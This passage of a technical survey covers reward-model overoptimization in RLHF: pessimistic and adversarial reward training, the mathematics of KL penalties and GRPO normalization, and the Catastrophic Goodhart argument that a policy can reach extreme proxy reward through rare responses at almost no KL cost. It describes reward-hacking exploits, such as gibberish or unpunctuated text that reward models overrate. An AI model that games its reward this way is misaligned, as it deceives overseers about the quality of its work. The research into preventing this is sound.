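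In the two-point example, τ limits where the learned reward can peak. The average score of the data is 0.375. If the ascent always finds the maximum, a model that fits the data exactly must peak at x = 0.5 when τ = 0.375. With τ = 0.625, the peak can lie anywhere from x = 0.33 to x = 1, the true maximum. With τ = 2, it can lie as far out as x = 2.9, where the true reward is −2.6. Choosing the best τ would require knowing how much better than the data a response can be.

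The penalty also needs a surrogate that is flexible enough to turn down. Suppose the surrogate is a straight line with slope a, fitted to the normally distributed data of the original example. Then k ascent steps move every design to the right by kηa. If each update treats the found designs as fixed, training settles at a slope of

a = 0.5 / (0.25 + αkη),

which is the ridge regression formula with λ = αkη. For a straight line, conservative training is just weight decay, and the maximum stays at the edge.

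After training, the search starts from the best design in the data and takes 50 ascent steps, the same number as in training, so that it stays where training has corrected the scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and under simplifying assumptions about how the network learns, the average score of the designs found by the ascent is no higher than their true average value. An individual design can still be overrated, and the guarantee doesn't cover designs the ascent can't reach.

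A 2021 evaluation of conservative models covered seven tasks involving proteins, DNA, superconductors and robots. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on the best one. On a normalized scale, the conservative models averaged 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate and 0.852 for ascent on the mean of several surrogates. They were the only method that beat the best design in the data on every task. In Ant Morphology, which optimizes the body of a simulated robot, plain ascent made good designs worse, ending at 0.293 when the best design in the data scored 0.565. Plain ascent did better than the conservative model at designing eight-letter DNA sequences, scoring 0.977 to 0.945. There are only 65,536 such sequences, which leaves less room for extreme errors.

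### Penalties on sensitivity to the weights

Conservative training corrects the surrogate only at inputs that its own ascent reaches. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) object that the effect on the rest of the surrogate is unclear, and that another search may visit regions that training never corrected. Their method, BOSS, uses a penalty that doesn't depend on the search. BOSS adds random noise to the surrogate's weights and measures how often the average prediction on the data changes by more than a threshold. Training reduces this frequency under the noise distribution that makes it highest.

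A follow-up by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, replaces random noise with the worst change to the weights of length at most ρ. For small ρ, the resulting change in the average prediction is about

ρ ‖∇_θ E_data[ f(x) ]‖,

where θ is the surrogate's weights. This method, IGNITE, limits that quantity during training. The gradient here is with respect to the weights, whereas the gradient penalties discussed earlier use the gradient with respect to the input.

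The argument for both methods is that if a small change to the weights would turn the surrogate into the true function, and no small change alters its predictions much, then its predictions must already be close to the truth. But weights fitted to limited data may not be that close to the right ones. The penalty also has no effect on a linear model w·h + c with fixed features h, because the gradient of the average prediction is the average of h with respect to w and 1 with respect to c, whatever the values of w and c. In the straight-line example, IGNITE would leave the slope at 2. In a deep network, the penalty can have an effect through the hidden layers.

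Dao and colleagues added each penalty to 11 existing optimizers. The gains below are in hundredths of the normalized score.

| | BOSS | IGNITE |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of optimizer and task | 66 | 44 |
| Improved | 56 | 35 |
| Worsened | 3 | 4 |
| Average gain where improved | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| Largest gain | 30 | 9.6 |

These gains are modest, and many are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Leaving out the single gain of 30 lowers the BOSS average to about 1.6. Counting every combination, including the failures, lowers the IGNITE average to about 1.5.

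On Ant Morphology, IGNITE, which makes the surrogate less sensitive, raised the score of plain ascent from 0.303 to 0.320, still far below the best design in the data. The conservative model, which uses pessimism instead, scored 0.897. Reducing sensitivity therefore did little to stop the search from leaving good designs for bad ones. L2 weight decay did no better, changing the scores of plain ascent on four tasks by +0.011, −0.007, +0.002 and −0.004.

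Dao and colleagues' objection to conservative models is fair but overstated. They say the method corrects only designs reached in the first few steps of ascent on an unregularized surrogate. In the original algorithm, the ascent takes 50 steps and restarts on the current surrogate throughout training. A longer search or a different kind of optimizer could still reach designs outside the corrected region. Conservative models can also be combined with BOSS, which improved their results on all six tasks by 0.003 to 0.036.

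### Excessive pessimism

Lowering the scores of unfamiliar designs can keep a search from finding better ones. In *ROMO*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023) studied searches that start from poor designs and can change only some of their features. Such a search often has to pass through unfamiliar designs to reach good ones, and it stops before reaching them if training has lowered the scores of the unfamiliar designs too much.

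Chen and colleagues tested this on a mathematical function of three inputs with several peaks, holding one input fixed. The starting points had an average true value of 0.12. Plain ascent raised this to 1.00 and ascent on conservative models raised it to 1.13, but some searches on the conservative models stopped at points that were not peaks of the true function. They suspect that training had lowered the scores around these points too far. In a second task, balancing the load between mobile phone base stations, the conservative model did slightly worse than plain ascent (92.2 versus 93.2), a difference within the variation between runs.

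The paper's own method estimates the value of an unfamiliar design from similar designs in the data, and penalizes the surrogate for scoring above this estimate. The penalty therefore depends on how similar designs performed, so a design doesn't lose score merely for being unfamiliar. The method reached 1.82 on the mathematical function and 94.4 on the base stations.

### From an adversarial policy to a text-generation loss

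For language, the counterpart of gradient ascent on a design is training a policy. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* starts from a reward model that trains against an adversarial policy. It adds to the Bradley-Terry loss the best result that any policy could achieve on the reward with a KL penalty:

L(r) + γ max_π { E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π₀) }.

The value of this maximum for a prompt x is β ln Z(x), where

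Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) e^( r(x, y)/β ).

Minimizing β ln Z lowers the score of each response in proportion to its probability under the best policy, π\*. In the earlier example, the 3,000-word response led by 27 points and had a probability of one in a million. At β = 1 its term in the sum is about 530,000, compared with about 1 for all the ordinary responses together, so nearly all of the reduction applies to the long response's score.

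Since the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, the reward model could also reduce ln Z by lowering all scores equally. Measuring scores relative to the preferred responses y⁺ prevents this and gives

L(r) − γ E[ r(x, y⁺) ] + γβ E[ ln Z(x) ].

This is close to the conservative loss because it lowers the scores of inputs an optimizer would find and raises the scores of good examples from the data. The researchers considered this version but rejected it because computing Z over the reference policy's responses takes a lot of computation.

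They instead rewrote the reward in terms of π\*, as r = β ln(π\*/π₀) + β ln Z. Up to an additive constant, the adversarial term then becomes −γβ E[ ln π\*(y⁺|x) ], the usual loss for training a language model to write the preferred responses. They then replaced π\* with a separate output head that predicts text from the same hidden states the reward head uses. In the default version, the text loss has a weight of 0.01 and the Bradley-Terry loss has a weight of 0.99.

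The last step removes the pessimism. When the reward determines π\*, making the preferred responses more probable requires lowering the scores of other responses, but a separate text head can learn to write the preferred responses without changing the score of an unfamiliar one. The method then only limits how far training can distort the pretrained hidden states.

The accuracy results fit this reading. With only 8,000 comparisons, fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.1% accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 68.8% when the pretrained layers stayed frozen. Adding the text loss raised accuracy to 71.9%. With 400,000 comparisons, the text loss raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on the unfamiliar dataset, but only from 72.1% to 73.2% on data like the training set.

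To test overoptimization, the researchers trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. They first drew up to 405 responses per prompt from a two-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With seven-billion-parameter reward models, this selection raised the gold score by 1.5 with the text loss and by 0.5 without it. They then trained the two-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass over the prompts. Both scores rose when the reward models were trained with the text loss, but with ordinary reward models the gold score began to fall early while the proxy score rose.

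The PPO runs used a KL coefficient (β) of zero, so the improvement can't come from a change in the scale of the scores relative to β, a possibility that complicates several experiments on limiting reward size. But the runs lasted only one pass, which is too short to rule out false maxima further away.

### Deductions for uncertainty

Pessimism can also take the form of a deduction from each score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives one for a linear reward head whose weights are uncertain. Let h be a response's hidden vector, Σ the covariance of these vectors over the reference model's responses, and Δ the error in the head's weights. If Δᵀ Σ Δ is at most B, the error can inflate the score by at most

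√B · √( hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h ).

Subtracting this amount penalizes movement in directions where the reference responses hardly vary. Moving one unit lowers the score by 2√B in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 10√B in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the straight-line example, the deduction is 2√B|x|, so the adjusted slope to the right of zero is 2 − 2√B. The maximum stays at x = 10 while B is below 1 and moves to x = 0 when B exceeds 1. The paper uses this result to justify a penalty during policy training.

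Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a probability distribution over scores. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, their pessimistic score is

−β ln E[ e^(−r/β) ].

Suppose a response is equally likely to deserve +10 or −10. Its pessimistic score is −9.3 at β = 1 and −0.5 at β = 100. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks, so a weaker KL penalty comes with a more pessimistic reward.

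Deducting reward for uncertainty is useful only if uncertainty indicates poor quality. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty by the disagreement between two reward models. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among responses they generated to cause disagreement. A deduction for disagreement would therefore mostly add noise close to the data, but would help identify poor responses far from it.

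### Training against an optimizer's own finds

Bukharin and colleagues therefore used disagreement between reward models to find bad examples instead of adjusting every score. They trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary response and marked as rejected, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, training a policy this way no longer produced such responses.

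The attacks succeeded even against leading reward models of the time. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had produced a worse response with a higher score.

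With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. Their highest gold score was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. The procedure took three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score too highly.

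PET, the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to conservative objective models. It draws 64 responses to each prompt and selects the one with the highest current score. It then lowers that score relative to the score of a response from the reference policy, while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons low. Selecting from samples replaces gradient ascent, so PET doesn't need to train an adversarial policy.

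PET was tested on summarization with one-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often another language model picked the policy's summary over a human-written one, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets. For the reference policy, the figure was 25.6%.

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
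| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to a collapse, but the pessimistic reward didn't. The best result with pessimism was barely better than the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty was worse than using either alone, which Xu and colleagues interpret as excessive pessimism. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET without a KL penalty scored 98.3 on the true reward, while the ordinary reward with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

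The pessimistic reward made distant responses less misleading, but the policy still moved far from the reference policy, reaching a divergence of 114. Picking the best of 64 samples stays within about 3.2 nats of the model that produced them, so PPO went far beyond the region that PET had searched, and the reward was still usable there. The theory behind PET doesn't explain this, because its guarantee covers only policies that select from samples and compares them only with policies that the dataset covers. For scores between −R and R, the bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is already about 22,000 at R = 5.

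## The KL penalty and what it does to the optimum

Unlike pessimistic training, a KL penalty leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, however unfamiliar it is. The penalty makes the best policy a reweighted copy of the reference policy, with weights that follow from a few lines of algebra.

### The best policy

For a single prompt, the objective E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) is an average over the policy's responses:

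J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ( π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ).

The products π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the only optimal policy. Any other policy scores lower on the objective by exactly β KL(π‖π\*), as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out.

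In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a plain response with probability 0.9 and an ornate one, which scores two points more, with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the products are 0.9 for the plain response and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 for the ornate one, so the best policy gives the ornate response 45% of the time. A policy that gives it 50% of the time scores only 0.005 lower on the penalized objective. At β = 2, the best policy gives the ornate response 23% of the time.

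*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the proof needs only the non-negativity of KL divergence and also works for continuous responses. The only condition is that Z is finite, which is always true if the reward has an upper limit but can fail for heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme scores are relatively common. The formula is older than RLHF. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

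A neural network may be unable to represent π\* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π\*). Training can also end well before the policy reaches π\*. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty affected the gold reward in their runs much as early stopping would.

Researchers can approximate π\* without training a policy by drawing responses from the reference policy and weighting each by e^(r/β). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) did this with 8,192 responses per prompt. The gold reward rose only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In a sample of this size, no response's share can grow by more than a factor of 8,192, which limits the KL divergence to about 9 nats. The method therefore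 can't show what happens to responses that the reference policy produces one time in a million.

### Zero probabilities

If π₀(y) is zero, π\*(y) is zero too, whatever the reward, because giving y any probability would make the KL divergence infinite, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes. A KL penalty therefore rules out any extrapolated maximum that the reference policy never produces.

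Language models rarely benefit from this, because they give every token some probability unless developers cut off the least likely ones. According to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, so does the best policy. That probability can still be negligible. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training on noisy pass-or-fail rewards. Any positive β keeps the policy from settling entirely on bad responses, but their share can come arbitrarily close to 100% as β approaches zero.

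### Bounded rewards and density ratios

Suppose that all the scores for a prompt lie between m and m + R. Then e^(r/β) is at most e^((m+R)/β) for every response. Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it is at least e^(m/β). Dividing one by the other gives

π\*(y) / π₀(y) ≤ e^(R/β).

The same limit applies to any group of responses. If the reference policy produces unfamiliar responses with probability p, the best policy produces them with probability at most p e^(R/β). When p is one in a million, an R/β of 9.2 or less keeps that probability below 1%.

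KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, so it can't exceed R/β, where R is the range of the reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that as 1/β increases, the best policy's KL divergence grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of its reward. Lowering β therefore never brings the best policy closer to the reference. The variance is at most R²/4, so the divergence also can't exceed R²/(8β²), which is a tighter limit than R/β when R/β is below 8.

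The table shows these limits for a reward with a range of 1.

| β | Highest density ratio | Highest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 100 |
| 0.001 | about 10^434 | 1,000 |

At β = 1, the policy can hardly move away from the reference. At β = 0.05, a response that occurs once in a million times can become nearly certain. At β = 0.001, so can a particular 300-token response with a reference probability of 10^−157. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used open-source training library, includes a recipe for reasoning models with β = 0.001, but the recipe uses GRPO, which rescales rewards and so changes this calculation.

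Many reward models also have a range far wider than 1. In the earlier example, RMSNorm limited the scores to a range of 128 points, so at β = 0.05 the density ratio can reach e^2,560. A ceiling on the reward restrains the best policy only if the ceiling is low compared with β.

The bound also assumes that the policy alone determines the outcome, which isn't true of an agent whose tools return random results. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a counterexample in which only the length of the episode is random. At each step the agent chooses between two actions that earn 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The best policy picks the rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), so an episode in which the agent picks it at all N steps has a density ratio of (2p)^N. At β = 1 the ratio is 45 for 10 steps and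 about 180 million for 50, and it has no upper limit. The paper proves the weaker guarantee that the ratio can become extreme only for outcomes that are rare even under the best policy.

### Reward scale and β

The scores affect π\* only through r/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows.

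Comparing two responses shows what β means:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · e^( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

At β = 1, the last factor is the reward model's odds that a person prefers y₁. If 90% of people would prefer it, the factor is 9. At β = 0.05, the factor is 9 to the 20th power, or about 10^19, so a small β turns a clear but ordinary preference into near-certainty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes the formula as pooling two opinions, with a weight of 1 on the reference policy and 1/β on the reward.

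The 3,000-word response from the first example leads by 27 points and has a reference probability of one in a million. The best policy produces it almost every time at β = 1, 42% of the time at β = 2 and 0.8% of the time at β = 3. Most of the change happens over a narrow range of β, so a modest change in the scale of the scores can determine whether the policy ends at the extrapolated maximum.

### The one-dimensional example

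Suppose again that the reference policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and that the proxy reward is a straight line with slope w. Without the limits on x, the proxy has no maximum, but there is still a best policy. The reference density is proportional to e^(−2x²), and multiplying it by e^(wx/β) gives

e^( −2x² + wx/β ) = constant × e^( −2(x − 0.25w/β)² ).

This is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.25w/β and the same variance as before, so the penalty only limits how far the distribution moves. The KL divergence from the reference is 2μ², and the average true reward, E[2x − x²], is 2μ − μ² − 0.25. The table shows the results for the fitted line, where w = 2.

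| β | Mean of x | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 200 | 19.75 | −80.25 |

The true reward peaks at 0.75 when β = 0.5, a gain of 1 over the reference policy's average of −0.25. Doubling β from there loses a quarter of the gain, while halving it loses all of the gain. At β = 0.05, the true reward is far below the reference policy's. Making the penalty too strong therefore does much less harm here than making it too weak by the same factor.

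The proxy reward doesn't show that 0.5 is the right value, because it rises steadily as β falls. The best β depends on where the true reward starts to fall, which the straight line doesn't represent, so developers have to find the best β by measuring the true reward.

### Weight decay as a stronger KL penalty

In the same example, weight decay with λ = 0.25 halves the proxy's slope to 1. At β = 0.5, the best policy then has a mean of 0.5, the same as with the original slope and β = 1. The true reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because β = 0.5 was already the best value without weight decay.

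When the KL penalty is too weak, the same mechanism makes weight decay look very effective. At β = 0.05, decay with λ = 2.25 cuts the slope to 0.2, which moves the policy's mean from 10 to 1 and raises the true reward from −80.25 to 0.75. Someone comparing the two reward models at this β would credit weight decay with preventing overoptimization. But the highest-scoring x is the same for both models, and raising β to 0.5 instead would have produced the same policy.

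With β fixed, any method that shrinks the scores can act as a stronger KL penalty. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence would remove this effect of scale. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a KL penalty with a penalty on squared rewards in a method for imitating experts. They note that the squared-reward penalty controls the size of the rewards but doesn't necessarily make them smooth.

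### When normalization cancels the effect

Developers can remove the scale of the scores before training by dividing them by their standard deviation over the reference policy's responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In the example this standard deviation is 0.5w, so the normalized slope is 2 for every positive w, and the mean at β = 0.5 is 1 whatever the strength of weight decay. Decay can still affect the policy by changing the order of the scores, but not in this example, because straight lines with positive slopes all rank the responses in the same order.

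*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target as common. This adjustment also cancels the effect of the reward's scale. In the example, a target of 2 nats gives a mean of 1 for every slope, because the adjustment lowers β whenever the scores shrink.

Otherwise, the effect of weight decay depends on where the training algorithm normalizes rewards. PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as combining the two into a single reward. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* also subtracts the penalty from the reward, then subtracts the average for the other responses to the prompt, without dividing by a standard deviation. Smaller scores therefore give the penalty more weight. PPO code often standardizes the training signal afterward, but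 this rescales the reward and the penalty together, so their ratio stays the same.

GRPO, by contrast, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation and usually adds the KL penalty afterwards. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* works this way by default, except that it sets β to zero, which turns the penalty off. Since the division cancels the scale of the scores, weight decay can't act as a stronger KL penalty by shrinking them.

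Vojnovic and Yun describe the division as replacing β with βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's own rewards for the prompt. As the policy concentrates on a few responses, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens. They also show that GRPO doesn't lead to π\*. Its usual estimate of the KL divergence has the right average value, but its gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. For large groups, and ignoring the algorithm's clipping of large updates, training settles at

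π(y) = π₀(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β ),

where A(y) is the number of standard deviations by which a response scores above the policy's average.

The density-ratio bound doesn't hold for this policy. If a prompt has two possible responses, the policy gives the higher-scoring one with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare it is under the reference and however small the difference in score. At β = 0.04, the library's default when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, this minimum is 99.8%. With the standard objective at the same β, a score difference of 0.01 points would multiply the odds of the better response by only 1.28. In practice, GRPO learns only from responses that the policy generates, so a response that never appears in a group can't benefit from this effect.

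Developers can change this behavior. Vojnovic and Yun show that they can essentially restore the standard optimum by subtracting the mean without dividing by σ and correcting the penalty's gradient. Dr. GRPO, a variant discussed in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), also leaves out the division, so the scale of the scores matters again. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch cancels a uniform change of scale but preserves differences between prompts.

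Another option is to subtract the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO normalizes it, which restores the equivalence between doubling the reward and halving β. Yao and colleagues argue against this because the penalty then changes each group's mean and standard deviation, which distorts the reward signal. They also found that the usual penalty ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. They add the missing term after normalization, which kept the policy closer to the reference in their main experiments on mathematical reasoning.

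Omitting the KL penalty is now common practice in GRPO, according to Hugging Face, which cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary. Those studies mostly concern reasoning tasks with checkable answers. With a learned reward, setting β = 0 removes the penalty's limit on optimization, so the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response.

### The reference policy and the reward model's data

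A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, which is not necessarily near the reward model's training data. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, according to Lambert. The comparisons used to train the reward model may come from other models. Hong and colleagues, for example, used training pairs from 17 language models.

Suppose the reward model in the one-dimensional example learned its line from data centered on 0, but the reference policy is a newer model centered on 2, with the same variance. The new reference has an average true reward of −0.25, the same as the original. At β = 0.5 the best policy is again one unit to the right of the reference, with a KL divergence of 2 nats. This shift lowers the average true reward to −3.25, whereas the same shift from the original reference raises it to 0.75. Raising β can only move the policy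 back toward 2, which is four standard deviations from the center of the data.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of various strengths with a method that directly estimates which responses the reward model's data cover. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to the reference. The other method avoided overoptimization even at larger KL divergences. These results suggest that a KL penalty strong enough to exclude every unreliable response would also exclude many that the reward model can score reliably.

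The reference policy can also contain shortcuts. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that a policy can collapse onto these with little KL penalty, because the penalty applies to responses that are unlikely under the reference and not to good responses that the policy drops. A much stronger penalty, with β = 1, acted on all changes alike, so it would also limit improvements.

Some methods move the anchor during training. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures the divergence from the recent checkpoint that generated the training responses and uses no separate reference model. This limits each update but not the total distance. In work on image-generating diffusion models, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that the effect of the reward can accumulate when the reference is repeatedly updated. If each round reaches its best policy and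 the next round uses that policy as its reference, k rounds multiply the original reference by e^(kr/β), as if β had been k times smaller. In the one-dimensional example with β = 0.5, each round ends only 2 nats from its own reference, but ten rounds move the mean to 10, which is 200 nats from the original reference.

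## How a policy can reach extreme rewards at a small KL cost

When the reward is bounded, a KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the reference. If the reward has no bound, or a very high one, the penalty can fail even while the KL divergence stays close to zero. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a response the policy gives once in a thousand times adds only a thousandth of the logarithm of its density ratio to the divergence, but a thousandth of its full score to the average reward.

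### A gain of 2,000 points for 0.02 nats

Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. The average score is 2. Scores above one million occur once in 10^12 responses and average two million. Suppose a second policy draws from these extreme responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average score is higher by about 0.001 × 2,000,000, or 2,000 points.

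If a policy raises the probability of a group of responses from p to ε and changes nothing else about their relative frequencies, its KL divergence from the reference is

ε ln(ε/p) + (1 − ε) ln( (1 − ε)/(1 − p) ).

Here the first term is 0.001 × ln(10^9), or 0.021, and the second is −0.001, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.020 nats. The cruder upper limit, ε ln(1/p), gives only 0.028 nats. At β = 1,000, the penalty would be 20 points, compared with a gain of 2,000.

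Higher thresholds give larger gains at a lower cost:

| Scores above | Probability given to them | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1% | 200 | 0.13 |
| 10^6 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 10^8 | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.0027 |
| 10^10 | 0.001% | 200,000 | 0.00034 |

If scores exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, the same gain of 2,000 points would require a KL divergence of about 1,990 nats, even with the exponential reweighting that gives the best policy under a KL penalty. The required divergence depends on how fast high scores become rare. A policy that always scores above t must diverge from the reference policy by at least ln(1/p) nats, where p is the reference policy's probability of such a score. This minimum is t nats for exponential tails but only 2 ln t for tails of 1/t², or about 28 nats when t is a million points.

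### The theorem and its premises

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, generalizes this example. It splits the proxy reward into the true reward V and an error X, and assumes that the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(score > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(at) P(score > t) grows without limit for every positive a. This includes tails that shrink as 1/t², but not exponential or normal tails.

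The proof follows the table. Suppose a policy raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is any gain we choose. Each of these scores exceeds t, so the average score rises by at least c in the limit of large t. The divergence is at most (c/t) ln(1/P(score > t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm eventually falls below a × t for every positive a, which puts the divergence below a × c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, however large c is.

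The theorem extends from scores to language models because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can then multiply the reference probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor, and its KL divergence from the reference equals the divergence between the two policies' score distributions.

The last premise is that the true reward is not heavy-tailed. A small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in true reward. For a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s, the gain is at most s√(2 KL). At 0.020 nats, that is a fifth of a standard deviation. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence and any gain in true reward shrink to zero, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't limit losses, so the average true reward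 could also fall if the rare responses were harmful enough. Someone who read a few dozen responses would probably see nothing unusual, since 999 in 1,000 come from the reference policy's ordinary behavior.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. With heavy tails, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, and then the true reward might grow too. They are less optimistic about training that holds the divergence near a target. In their sketch, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits account for most of the reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses to make the exploits more extreme raises the reward more than making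 them rarer does.

Sampling is another obstacle to reaching extreme rewards. In a run of two million responses, an unchanged reference policy would have about a two-in-a-million chance of producing even one score above one million. Such a score would stand out in the training logs. A policy that can't approach extreme responses step by step would have to work out what they look like without trying them.

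The same failure can occur without a KL penalty, when a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference policy's average, because nearly every very high score comes from a large error.

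### The tails of tested reward models

Any reward model with a limited input length has a highest score, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The argument still matters in practice if scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. If the scores are confined to a range of 128 points, as in the RMSNorm example, moving 0.1% of the probability raises the average score by at most 0.13 points.

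Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, and so were the OpenAssistant model's scores for sequences of random tokens. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were too. The best sequence found by an automated search for high scores scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with probability about e^(−1,340). A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.3 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.019 points.

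These results suggest light tails but can't establish them. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal scores that occur once in a billion responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of all responses, so the same response still scores highest. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty at β = 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. Stretching the scores thus had the opposite effect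 to shrinking them with weight decay.

In another experiment, they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in an unmodified reward model. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of its scores grew heavier than normal, and the gold reward again rose and then fell. The theorem concerns tails under the reference policy, so this result doesn't confirm its premise, but it shows that light tails in ordinary samples are weak evidence about what an optimizer can find. Penalties on higher powers of the density ratio, such as the chi-squared penalty, kept the gold reward from collapsing in both experiments.

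### Light tails and independence

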